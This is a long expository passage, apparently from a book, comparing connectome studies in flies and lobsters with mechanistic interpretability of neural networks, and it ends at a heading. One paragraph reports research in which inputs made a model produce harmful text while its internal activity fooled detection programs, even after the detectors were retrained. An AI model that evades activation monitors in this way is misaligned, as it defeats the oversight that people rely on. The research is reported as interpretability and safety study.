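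Knowing the strength of every connection still leaves the properties of the neurons themselves unknown. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studies models in which the unknowns include each neuron's gain, which is how steeply its output rises with its input, and its bias, which shifts the input level at which it responds. In a network of 1,000 neurons, a complete table of connections has a million entries. The gains and biases add only 2,000 unknowns, but different values for them can produce very different activity.

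Beiran and Litwin-Kumar measured how far recordings can make up for this. They used a "teacher" network to stand for the animal, and gave a "student" network the same connections but not the teacher's gains and biases. They then adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, and checked whether it also matched the others. They tested several networks, including models of a movement circuit in the fly larva and the heading circuit in the adult fly, both based on real connectomes. Recordings from a small number of neurons were enough for a student with the connectome to predict the unrecorded ones well above chance, but not enough for a student without it.

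The minimum number of recordings depends on the dimensionality of the network's activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in the neurons' joint activity, and not on the number of neurons. If 10,000 neurons rise and fall together in only five patterns, a few well-chosen recordings may be enough, while a much smaller network with 100 independent patterns may need more. The theory also estimates which neurons to record first. This is encouraging for work on large brains, but the student networks had exactly the right connections. A real connectome contains errors, and real neurons don't follow the model's equations exactly.

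Wiring can predict some behaviour before anyone fits the remaining parameters. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports a simulation of 172,433 neurons from an adult fly's brain and nerve cord. The researchers trained nothing and kept every parameter at its value from an earlier model of the brain. Two fixed rules connected the network to a simulated body, which reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources in nine arenas. With a control network, in which each neuron kept the number and signs of its connections but had different partners, the body reached 18 per cent.

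That large difference is hard to explain unless the exact wiring matters for following an odour. But someone had to choose the two rules and the original parameters, and the network failed at some other things that flies do. The researchers traced those failures to an electrical synapse missing from the wiring diagram and to the brain's ongoing activity. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) draws a similar distinction for the fly larva. It attributes the network's overall response to the number and strength of each neuron's connections, but it attributes the routes that inputs take through the network to the exact wiring.

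Chemical modulation is harder to add to these models than connection strengths are. A neuromodulator is a chemical that changes how neurons or synapses behave, often in many cells at once. A circuit can therefore produce different patterns of activity at different times, even if its wiring stays the same. The fly motion model leaves modulation out, and a single set of fitted strengths could at best describe the circuit in one chemical state.

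Of the things a wiring diagram leaves out, the task is the easiest to overlook, because investigators often know what a circuit is for before they see its wiring. The microprocessor had the same wiring whichever game it ran, because the game is a program stored outside the chip. The fly's visual system likewise does more than detect motion, and training the same network on another task could have produced different parameters. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) tries to infer the task from the wiring instead. Seung argues from the pattern of inputs that six other cell types in the optic lobe help the fly see shapes by responding to the orientation of lines, a specific prediction that experimenters can test.

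Such inferences depend on how the investigator models activity, as well as on the diagram. For example, some researchers found short paths between almost any two neurons in the fly's connectome and inferred that signals might spread efficiently through the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* models activity on the same kind of diagram and finds many small groups of neurons that barely affect the rest. According to the paper, experiments that stimulate neurons are needed to find out how far signals really spread.

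### Many circuits with one rhythm

An investigator who knows the wiring and the behaviour might still hope to infer the missing connection strengths. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, tested this on a circuit that drives rhythmic movements in the lobster's stomach. In this pyloric rhythm, the pacemaker neurons always fire first, then a neuron called LP, and then the PY neurons. The pacemaker neurons inhibit the others, which fire on the rebound when the inhibition ends.

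Prinz and colleagues reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which makes 150 combinations of neurons. Each synapse had one of five or six strengths, from zero up to a value that almost fixes the receiving neuron's voltage, which makes 135,000 combinations of strengths. They simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

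The neurons fired in the right order in 4,047,375 circuits, or 20 per cent. The researchers then used recordings from 99 lobsters to define a normal range for 15 features, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. This stricter standard left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the original 20 million. It would take about 24 yes-or-no questions to single out one of the 20 million, and knowing that a circuit produces a normal rhythm reduces that number by only five or six.

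The remaining circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses occurred at every strength the researchers had tried. One of those strengths was zero, so a normal rhythm doesn't prove that any particular one of these six synapses exists.

The normal range might have been too wide, so Prinz and colleagues also chose one fast, one medium and one slow circuit and looked for others within 10 per cent of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 such circuits, and most of the synapses still varied over the whole range. A 2026 study with a different kind of model neuron, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, also found circuits with similar pyloric rhythms and very different parameters. Seven of the 15 parameters each varied over more than 94 per cent of the allowed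 range.

These are simulations, and real lobsters may not use all the circuits that would work. But experimenters have found severalfold differences between animals in the electrical properties of the same identified neuron, so at least some of this variety is real.

The rhythm did reveal a few things about the circuit. The synapse from LP to PY had a conductance above 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the circuits with a normal rhythm, and it is weak in real lobsters too. The fast, medium and slow sets also had different versions of the pacemaker, so the speed of the rhythm is evidence about that neuron. As with Yordanov and colleagues' yeast networks, an investigator can trust what all or nearly all the surviving candidates share, even if she can't choose between them.

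Averaging measurements across animals can mislead an experimenter. A circuit's output depends on the combination of its synapse strengths, so a strong synapse in one place may make up for a weak one elsewhere. If she measures each synapse in a different lobster and builds a model from the averages, the model may not produce the rhythm that every lobster produced. She also can't safely infer a circuit's activity from its synapse strengths alone. Prinz and colleagues show five circuits with identical synapse strengths but different neurons that produce very different activity.

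Disturbing the circuit is a better approach than making more recordings of its ordinary rhythm, which would help little because hundreds of different circuits already match it closely. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* reports that circuits which look the same may respond differently to a disturbance. In a network of rhythmic neurons, for example, injecting current can shift the timing of the cycle in a way that reveals the strengths of individual connections. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes tests of 100 model circuits with similar rhythms but different parameters. The rhythms tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own properties, so an experimenter may need to change the synapses more to see a difference.

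Experimenters can also disturb the circuit with neuromodulators, as animals do themselves. The pyloric circuit produces many different patterns under different modulators. Prinz and colleagues suggest that requiring a model to work under several modulators could rule out more candidates, since a set of strengths that produces a normal rhythm in one chemical state may fail in another.

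## What a neural network's architecture tells about its mechanisms

An artificial neural network is a program, and the strength of every connection is a number in a file, called a weight, so it has none of the gaps that make a connectome hard to use. Investigators can read any weight, set any unit to any value, and repeat an experiment on the same network as often as they like. But a training program, not an engineer, sets the weights. It starts with random ones and adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's errors. Engineers can describe this procedure exactly and still not know how the finished network arrives at its answers. Jonas and Kording were in much the same position when they could simulate a chip perfectly but couldn't recover its adders.

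Engineers choose a neural network's architecture, which determines what parts exist and how numbers can pass between them. This knowledge of the network's structure is unusually reliable because the network can only run as its code specifies. It rules out some mechanisms before anyone runs an experiment, though fewer than one might hope.

### What the design of a transformer rules out

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which starts as a code for the token and often its position in the text. The list then goes through a series of layers. Each layer usually contains several attention heads, which copy information from one token's list to another's, and a small network that works on one token's list at a time. Every part reads the list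 and adds its output to it, so the list is a running sum of the starting code and all the outputs so far.

An attention head finds the token to copy information from by matching a query against keys. It computes the query from the current token's list, and a key and a value from the list of each token within its reach. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies.

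Three constraints follow from this design. Influence runs only from earlier to later layers, so a head can't affect another head in its own layer or an earlier one. Only heads move information between tokens, so any mechanism that relates two words must include at least one head. In models that write text from left to right, heads can take information only from the current token and earlier ones, so no information from a later word can enter an earlier word's list.

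Generating text provides one way round the first constraint. The model adds each predicted token to the text and runs again, so the last layer's output can affect the first layer on the next run, but only through the choice of token. An investigator can ignore this loop when studying a single prediction, but not when studying a long chain of written reasoning.

Otherwise the layers form strict tiers, and nothing in a transformer corresponds to the worm's extrasynaptic signals.

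### Induction heads

Suppose a text begins "Ada Quill met Tom and Ada". A language model will often predict "Quill" next, even if the name never occurred in its training data. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic traced this ability in small transformers to what they called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it.

The architecture shows why one layer isn't enough for this. To predict "Quill", a head at the second "Ada" has to copy it from token 2, which comes just after the first "Ada". But when the first layer runs, token 2's list contains only its own word and position, so its key can't match a query for "Ada". The head could find token 1, the first "Ada", but token 1's list has no information about what comes next, because heads can't read from later tokens.

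In a network with two layers, a head in the first layer can copy the preceding token into each token's list, so the list for "Quill" also includes "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, a head in the second layer can match it to the "Ada" in that list and copy "Quill".

A single layer could still raise the probability of every word that has already occurred, which would often help. But in 2024 Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky proved that a one-layer transformer can do the full task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer one needs to be.

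Two layers also allow a different mechanism, which uses positions. At the second "Ada", a first-layer head attends to the first "Ada" and copies its position number, 1. A second-layer head then attends to the next position, 2. On ordinary text, this mechanism gives the same predictions as the standard one, and it satisfies the same constraints.

An experimenter can tell the two mechanisms apart by erasing what the first layer's heads added at a single token. Erasing it at "Quill" removes the record of "Ada", so the standard mechanism fails but the position mechanism still works. If she erases it at the second "Ada" instead, only the position mechanism fails. She can work out where to intervene from the architecture, although the architecture doesn't determine which mechanism the network uses.

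She first has to find the heads, and layer order helps less with this. The smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. An induction mechanism needs one head that affects another, and there are 144 × 143 = 20,592 ordered pairs. A head can affect only heads in later layers, which rules out the 1,584 pairs within a single layer and half of the rest, leaving 9,504. Finding one pair among 20,592 would take about 14.3 yes-or-no questions, and finding one among 9,504 would take about 13.2, so layer order saves about one question.

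Layer order removes a larger share of longer mechanisms, but more candidates remain in total:

| Heads in the chain | Ordered choices | Allowed by layer order | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,592 | 9,504 | 46% |
| 3 | 2,924,064 | 380,160 | 13% |
| 4 | 412,293,024 | 10,264,320 | 2.5% |

The fly's connectome rules out a far larger share of the possible connections between components than a transformer's architecture does. Any attention head in a transformer can affect any head in a later layer, because all the heads read from and add to the same running sum.

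The experimenter therefore has to rule out most pairs by testing behaviour. One common test is to give the model a random series of tokens twice. Knowledge of language doesn't help to predict such a series, so a model that predicts the second half well must be copying from the first. The experimenter records which tokens each head copies from. She looks for heads that mostly copy from the preceding token, and others that copy from the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. If three heads fit the first description and five fit the second, at most 15 of the 9,504 pairs remain. She still has to intervene on these heads, since a head may copy from the right token without copying anything that matters.

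*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pair of steps in small models trained on Python code. In the task, a program creates a variable called "current" as either a set or a string, and the model later has to continue the code in a way that suits the type. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the place where the program states the type. A head in layer 6 then uses the name to find that place and copies the type. Copying a label and later searching for it may therefore be a common module in transformers, like the receptors and switches that biologists try first.

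### Clock arithmetic

When a network's architecture allows too many possible mechanisms, knowledge of the task can suggest which ones to consider. The best-studied example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers train small networks to add on an n-hour clock and represent the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so the input doesn't show that 5 comes after 4.

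In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published an analysis of single-layer transformers that had learned this task. They found wave patterns of three to eight frequencies in the weights and activity, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). Mathematicians have long known that clock addition is the same as adding angles, and that waves are the natural way to describe anything that repeats around a circle, which is the subject of Fourier analysis. The wave patterns therefore suggested an algorithm.

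The network places a on a circle at the angle A = 2πfa/n, where f is a frequency, and b at the angle B = 2πfb/n. It then adds the angles using the school formula cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

One frequency is not enough in practice. With n = 59 and f = 1, an answer that is wrong by one hour still scores 0.99. Adding the scores for f = 21 lowers that answer's total to 0.38, compared with 2 for the right answer. But an answer that is wrong by three hours then totals 1.86, so the network needs more frequencies to separate the right answer clearly from the rest. Nanda and colleagues supported their account by removing parts of the network and checking whether it could still add.

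The formula requires the network to multiply numbers from two different tokens. The running sum can only add them, so researchers attributed the multiplication to attention, which multiplies each value by the strength of a match. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues tested a related design in which each head gives all tokens the same fixed strength. They reported that these networks used a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza. They called the earlier one the Clock.

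In the Pizza algorithm, the network adds the points on the circle that represent the numbers a and b, instead of adding their angles A and B. The sum lies in the direction halfway between A and B, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the numbers are, because cos A + cos B = 2 × cos((A − B)/2) × cos((A + B)/2). If a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the sum is close to the centre and gives hardly any information, so the network has to rely on other frequencies. Zhong and colleagues therefore looked for a dependence on the distance between a and b as a sign of the Pizza algorithm. They also found both algorithms in a single network.

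This seemed to show that knowledge of the task can suggest an algorithm that is correct for one network but wrong for another trained on the same data. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues extended the original idea in another way, proposing that networks use a generalised form of the Clock for related tasks, such as combining two rearrangements of a list. Dashiell Stander and colleagues analysed networks trained on that task under the same conditions and found that the networks sorted the rearrangements into groups instead. As with the high-energy intermediate, researchers had applied a successful schema to a similar problem, where it seems to have been wrong.

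### One algorithm or several

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a clock has 91 (7 × 13) hours. If an hour leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced hours, and only one hour is in both sets.

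A clock with a prime number of hours has no such sets. But a unit that follows a wave of frequency f still responds to a limited group of hours, which are close together when counted round the clock in steps of a suitable size. The right answer belongs to the groups that the active units pick out, and combining several frequencies singles it out. McCracken and colleagues found units of this kind in transformers and in simpler networks with one to four layers.

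They also proved how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network uses m frequencies chosen at random and gives each answer the sum of their scores. The right answer then beats every wrong one by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) ÷ (ln(π/δ) − 1)

This gives seven frequencies for a 59-hour clock, with a lead of a fifth of the maximum score and a probability of 0.9. A clock a hundred times larger needs only 12. In the trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the clock's size, n.

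An abstract description that fits every network might do so because it rules out very little. This one at least makes a prediction about the number of frequencies, and that prediction could have been wrong. The description also has a limit that depends on architecture, since networks with one hidden layer and no trainable input embedding use all the available frequencies, about n/2.

In a second paper by much of the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the Clock doesn't occur in practice. They grouped all the units with the same frequency and studied the shape each group's joint activity forms over all pairs of inputs. The shape is a flat disc, which is the Pizza, if the waves for a and b are in step within each unit, and a torus (the surface of a ring) if the waves are independent.

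The supposed Clock networks had discs, including a trained network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' files. Two dimensions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in that network's activity, as in the Pizza network, and it also showed the dependence on distance that was supposed to identify the Pizza. Across hundreds of trained networks, those with fixed attention and those with learned attention were almost indistinguishable by these measures. Only a network that received the two inputs side by side, without adding them first, formed a torus.

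This is good evidence against the original division between the two architectures. The proof that a Clock can't arise is less general, because it assumes that each unit's input is one wave in a plus one wave in b. Earlier measurements support this assumption for first-layer units. Everyone still agrees that the network starts by placing numbers on circles and ends with scores that peak at the right answer. They disagree about the step between. Whether the disc and the torus count as one mechanism depends partly on how much detail a description should include. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count them as one family because flattening a torus in the right way produces the disc.

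He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, work out how the units combine. They trained networks with 512 hidden units to add numbers on a 23-hour clock. Each unit settled on a single frequency. Its input wave had a phase, or starting point, of φ, and its output wave had a phase of 2φ. Among units with the same frequency, the phases φ were spread evenly around the circle.

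The even spread matters because a single unit gives a poor answer. In the version that is easiest to analyse, a unit squares its input. With ω = 2πf/n, its contribution to the score of answer c is

(cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ))² × cos(ωc + 2φ)

Averaging over evenly spread phases cancels most of the terms that come from multiplying this out, and leaves

½ cos(ω(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(ω(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(ω(2b − c))

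The first term peaks at the right answer. The other two peak half as high, at twice a and twice b, which are wrong unless a and b are equal. The right answer therefore gets the largest total when the network sums over all the frequencies. He et al. compare this to a majority vote that cancels out the errors of individual units.

These analyses all start from waves because earlier researchers knew that waves suit the task. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tries to derive the waves from the training data instead. For each value of a, a table shows which answer goes with which b. Each table moves all the numbers round the clock by a fixed amount. A wave keeps its frequency when it moves round a circle, so waves are the patterns that every table leaves intact apart from a shift. Linear algebra can find these patterns without mentioning clocks.

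Early in training, each frequency in a unit then develops almost independently of the others. If a frequency has strength s in both inputs and the output, s changes at a rate of roughly Cs² − λs, where C is a constant and λ is the weight decay, a setting that makes the training program shrink all weights slightly at every step. A frequency grows only if s starts above λ/C, so the random starting weights determine which frequencies survive. Wang and colleagues trained networks on data in which a tenth of the answers were wrong. Networks without weight decay memorised everything and failed on new sums, while those with a suitable amount learned to add without learning the wrong answers.

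This suggests that knowing the training data can sometimes replace knowing the mathematics of the task. Wang and colleagues also used the method to predict the frequency that networks would learn for another operation, XOR, and found that frequency in experiments. But the derivation assumes a small network with small starting weights, and tables that describe the whole task. Nobody has comparable tables for the text that large language models learn from.

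### Studying networks like organisms

If neither the design nor the task determines the mechanism, researchers need a general method for finding it. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook propose taking one from the life sciences. Most methods for explaining AI systems answer one narrow question at a time, such as which words in an application led a program to reject it. Kästner and Crook argue that no collection of such answers shows how the system works as a whole or how it will behave in new situations. They want researchers to treat a sufficiently complex network like an organism, combining decomposition and localisation with systematic experiments.

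Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues generated the images that most activated each unit in its first five layers, and sorted the units into families that respond to lines, curves and other features. They then traced the connections backwards from the curve detectors. Units that detect simple edges feed units that detect short lines, which feed units that detect longer lines and slight curves, and these feed the curve detectors. The circuit involves about 50,000 weights.

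The researchers also considered whether the units might respond to particular curved objects rather than to curves in general. They tested the units with artificial images and found that the responses did not depend on a curve's colour or on whether it was filled in. Finally, one researcher set the weights of an empty network by hand to carry out the inferred steps, and this network responded to the same images in much the same way as the original. This shows that the proposed mechanism can produce the behaviour, and the traced connections are evidence that InceptionV1 uses it.

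InceptionV1's architecture does not specify the curve circuit. Early layers process small patches of the image and later layers combine the results, so a build-up from edges to curves is a natural guess. But the architecture would fit circuits for many other shapes equally well. Kästner and Crook therefore stress that they are interested in the structure a network learns rather than the one its designers specify.

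A sceptic could object that decades of work with these strategies haven't explained the brain. Kästner and Crook reply that neural network researchers have advantages over biologists. They know the architecture, the training data and every weight, they can perform any intervention exactly, and they can build networks that are easier to study. These are real advantages, but the analysts of a microprocessor had most of the same knowledge. The more promising point is that findings about one network may carry over to others. The work on modular addition gives this some support, though only for one very simple task.

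### Parts without a stable role

The strategies that Kästner and Crook recommend require parts whose roles researchers can identify, and a trained network may not have such parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the obvious parts, such as single units and attention heads, often don't match any one function, and that the same unit may respond to several unrelated things. The philosopher Kathleen Creel doubts that a map of such tiny, simple and numerous parts would help much. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, answers that researchers can work with larger parts, such as circuits and patterns of activity. Researchers must then choose which larger parts to use, because the architecture doesn't determine them.

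Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study the same animal as organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the real one. On this view, researchers should judge a division by whether it helps them understand, predict or control what interests them. The parts in any useful division still have to behave consistently enough to support predictions.

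Removing a layer from a neural network can lead a researcher to underestimate the layer's role. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed layers one at a time from a language model called Chinchilla 7B while it recalled facts. Some layers contributed a lot to the answer, yet removing them made little difference, because later layers changed their output and typically restored about 70 per cent of what was lost. This compensation happened within a single run, so the model had no chance to relearn. An experimenter may similarly underestimate a brain area's role if she destroys only one of two areas that back each other up.

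Knowing the architecture helps when a researcher removes a layer from a neural network. Only later layers can compensate for the loss, so she knows where to look. She can also hold those layers' outputs at the values they had before the removal, which nobody can do in a zebra finch's brain, and measure the missing layer's direct contribution.

Luke Bailey and colleagues (2024) searched for inputs that made a model produce harmful text while its internal activity looked harmless to detection programs. They found such inputs, and when they retrained a detection program on the successful attacks, new attacks got past it again more than 70 times. A model can evidently produce the same behaviour with many different patterns of activity, so a pattern's apparent meaning may hold only for the kinds of input that researchers have tried. Because these attacks came from a deliberate search, they don't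 show how often a pattern's meaning changes on ordinary inputs.

### Training networks with fewer connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a neural network's structure readable from the start. After every training step, their program sets all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A missing weight rules out a direct influence between the two units it would have connected, so the wiring rules out far more than the order of the layers does.

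The models were tested on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a line of Python. For each task, a second program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task well enough when all the other units were fixed at their average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well overall. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

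The smallest example is a circuit of nine connections that closes quoted text with the matching type of quotation mark. One unit in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either type, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and the second unit's signal to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough for a list inside a list. If this is the mechanism, the average should fall too low in a very long nested list, and the model should close it with only one bracket. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close an unnested list with two. Gao and colleagues found both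 errors. These errors are better evidence for the mechanism than the model's correct answers, which any correct method of counting would also explain.

Even so, the researchers doubt that anyone could have found this circuit from the network's connections alone. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers used their knowledge of the task to choose which ones to follow. They are more hopeful about the quotation-mark circuit, whose four components have only 41 connections in total. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

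Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some concepts are still spread over several units that also do other things. The researchers think sparse models will probably never match the most capable models, and they accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

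A sparse model may also work differently from an ordinary one. Very long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability, which is some evidence that the two are alike. As a more direct test, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with translators that convert its activity into that of an existing ordinary model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar change had a weaker effect in a second task, deciding whether a line should end in a colon.

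## Why interventions on neural networks need prior assumptions

Experimenters can set a neural network's units exactly, so their interventions come about as close to Woodward's ideal as real interventions can. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this control hasn't by itself led to an understanding of the networks. Experiments on networks small enough to search thoroughly suggest that exact interventions usually leave many mechanisms possible.

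### Many mechanisms in one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, so they could check every possible circuit. They tried both strategies that people use on larger networks. In the circuit-first strategy, researchers find a circuit and then work out what it computes. In the algorithm-first strategy, they start with an algorithm and look for it in the network.

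For the circuit-first strategy, they ran each circuit without the network's other units and connections, and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading was valid if the gates agreed with the units' activity from layer to layer. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations of how one tiny network computes XOR.

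An example from another network of the same size helps explain these numbers. One unit in its first hidden layer is most active when both inputs are off, less active when one is on, and least active when both are on. To read this unit as a gate, a researcher has to decide which levels count as "true". The unit means "not both" if the top two levels count, and "neither" if only the top level does. Another unit in the same layer has the same three levels. XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so either unit could supply "not both" while the other supplies "neither". Méloux and colleagues list 24 valid readings of one circuit that contains these units, 12 for each way of assigning the two roles.

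Some of this variety comes from requiring each unit to be described as a logic gate. A researcher who instead described both units as counting the inputs that are off wouldn't have to choose between the readings. But she would be relying on a different assumption about what units represent, and would still have dozens of circuits to choose from.

For the algorithm-first strategy, Méloux and colleagues took only two algorithms for XOR and looked for placements, meaning groups of units in the network that might carry out an algorithm's intermediate steps. They called a placement perfect if changing a step in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always led to the same output. They found 159 non-redundant perfect placements, including some for each algorithm. Experimenters can often distinguish causal graphs in the same equivalence class by intervening, but the interventions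 in this test could not distinguish these placements because each placement had passed all of them.

The median number of explanations rose as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. The circuit-first figures are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that leave out a sizeable part of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

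Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to four, and then stopped changing significantly. They had expected a fall, because a network with more tasks has to use its units more efficiently. A large language model has vastly more units and tasks than these toy networks, so it is hard to infer from these results whether it would have more explanations or fewer.

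Méloux and colleagues also tested a somewhat larger network, which tells handwritten zeros from ones. It starts with 784 inputs and two layers of 128 units, and narrows to layers of three. They couldn't search the wide part, but they found 3,209 working circuits in the narrow part. Any working circuit in the wide part could continue through any of these, so if the whole network has one working circuit, it has at least 3,209. This is still weak evidence about language models, since the part they searched was as small as before. They reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

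### How researchers match an algorithm to a network

The algorithm-first strategy relies on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. Roughly, the simple model does so if every intervention on it has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the detailed model. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in 2021.

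Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give the example of a language model that adds two-digit numbers. One hypothesis is that it adds the way children learn to in school, with a variable that records whether to carry a one. The carry is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. If we replace the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second, the school algorithm gives 81 instead of 91. To test whether the model does the same, an experimenter runs it on 18 + 11 and saves the activity that she thinks represents the carry. She then runs it on 27 + 64 with the saved activity inserted and checks whether the answer is 81. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps in which the model and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes this accuracy as a graded measure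 of how faithful an explanation is.

The carry may not have its own unit, so the experimenter also needs an alignment map. This is a reversible function, φ, that converts a layer's activity, h, into a new list of numbers, some of which represent the algorithm's variables. She computes φ(h) for both sums, copies the number for the carry from one list to the other, and uses the inverse, φ⁻¹, to convert the result back into activity.

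The simplest map leaves the activity unchanged, so each variable has to match particular units. With a linear map, such as a rotation, a variable can match a direction, which is a weighted sum of units. With a non-linear map, a variable can match a much more complicated pattern. Distributed alignment search, also due to Geiger and colleagues, trains the map to make the swaps agree with the algorithm as often as possible.

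An explanation can agree with a network without being useful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation of a circuit as a causal model that abstracts the circuit through an alignment. By this definition, every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself. Researchers want something simpler than the circuit, so they need an alignment that translates between the circuit and the simpler model, but that alignment may also perform the network's computation.

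### A map that fits any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this danger is as serious as it could be. If the map may be any reversible function, it can match any algorithm for a task to any network, on five conditions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite. This is true of all texts and of all digital images.
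2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activity. The researchers show that this is almost certainly true of a transformer with random weights, if its arithmetic is exact.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that would produce it. This can fail in theory for models with a large vocabulary, but seems to hold in practice.
4. The steps of the algorithm fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
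5. The network gives the right answers.

The proof builds the map layer by layer, and the addition example illustrates the idea. A network could memorise every two-digit sum and never carry anything. Its activity for 27 + 64 would still differ from its activity for every other sum, so a complicated enough map could identify the sum. The map would put a 1 in the place reserved for the carry, since 7 + 4 is more than 9, and store the identity of the sum in the other places.

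Now the experimenter replaces the 1 with a 0. The list then describes "27 + 64 without a carry", which never occurs when the network runs normally. Whoever builds the map can therefore translate this list back into any activity they like, including activity that makes the network answer 81. Such activity exists because of the third condition, and the listed inputs take up very little of the continuous range of possible activity, so plenty is left to assign to this list. The network passes the test although it has no carry, because the map computes the carry and also changes the answer to match.

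The theorem doesn't imply that a training program could find such a map from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to find one for the indirect object task, in which a model has to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The algorithm they tested uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name.

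The experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the non-linear map was a reversible neural network. With randomly initialised models, which couldn't do the task, the interchange accuracy was 100 per cent at every size. The map also fitted the algorithm, though less accurately, to fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The fifth condition therefore seems unnecessary in practice.

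A simpler task gave a similar result. A small network was given two pairs of vectors and had to judge whether the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, interchange accuracy for the most natural algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network keeps the intermediate comparisons. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons were kept. The most complex map scored over 80 per cent even on an untrained network.

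The map scored perfectly on the indirect object task when the test sentences were new but the names in them had appeared in its training data. When the names were also new, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned a great deal about particular names and little about how the model handles names in general.

### Linearity as background knowledge

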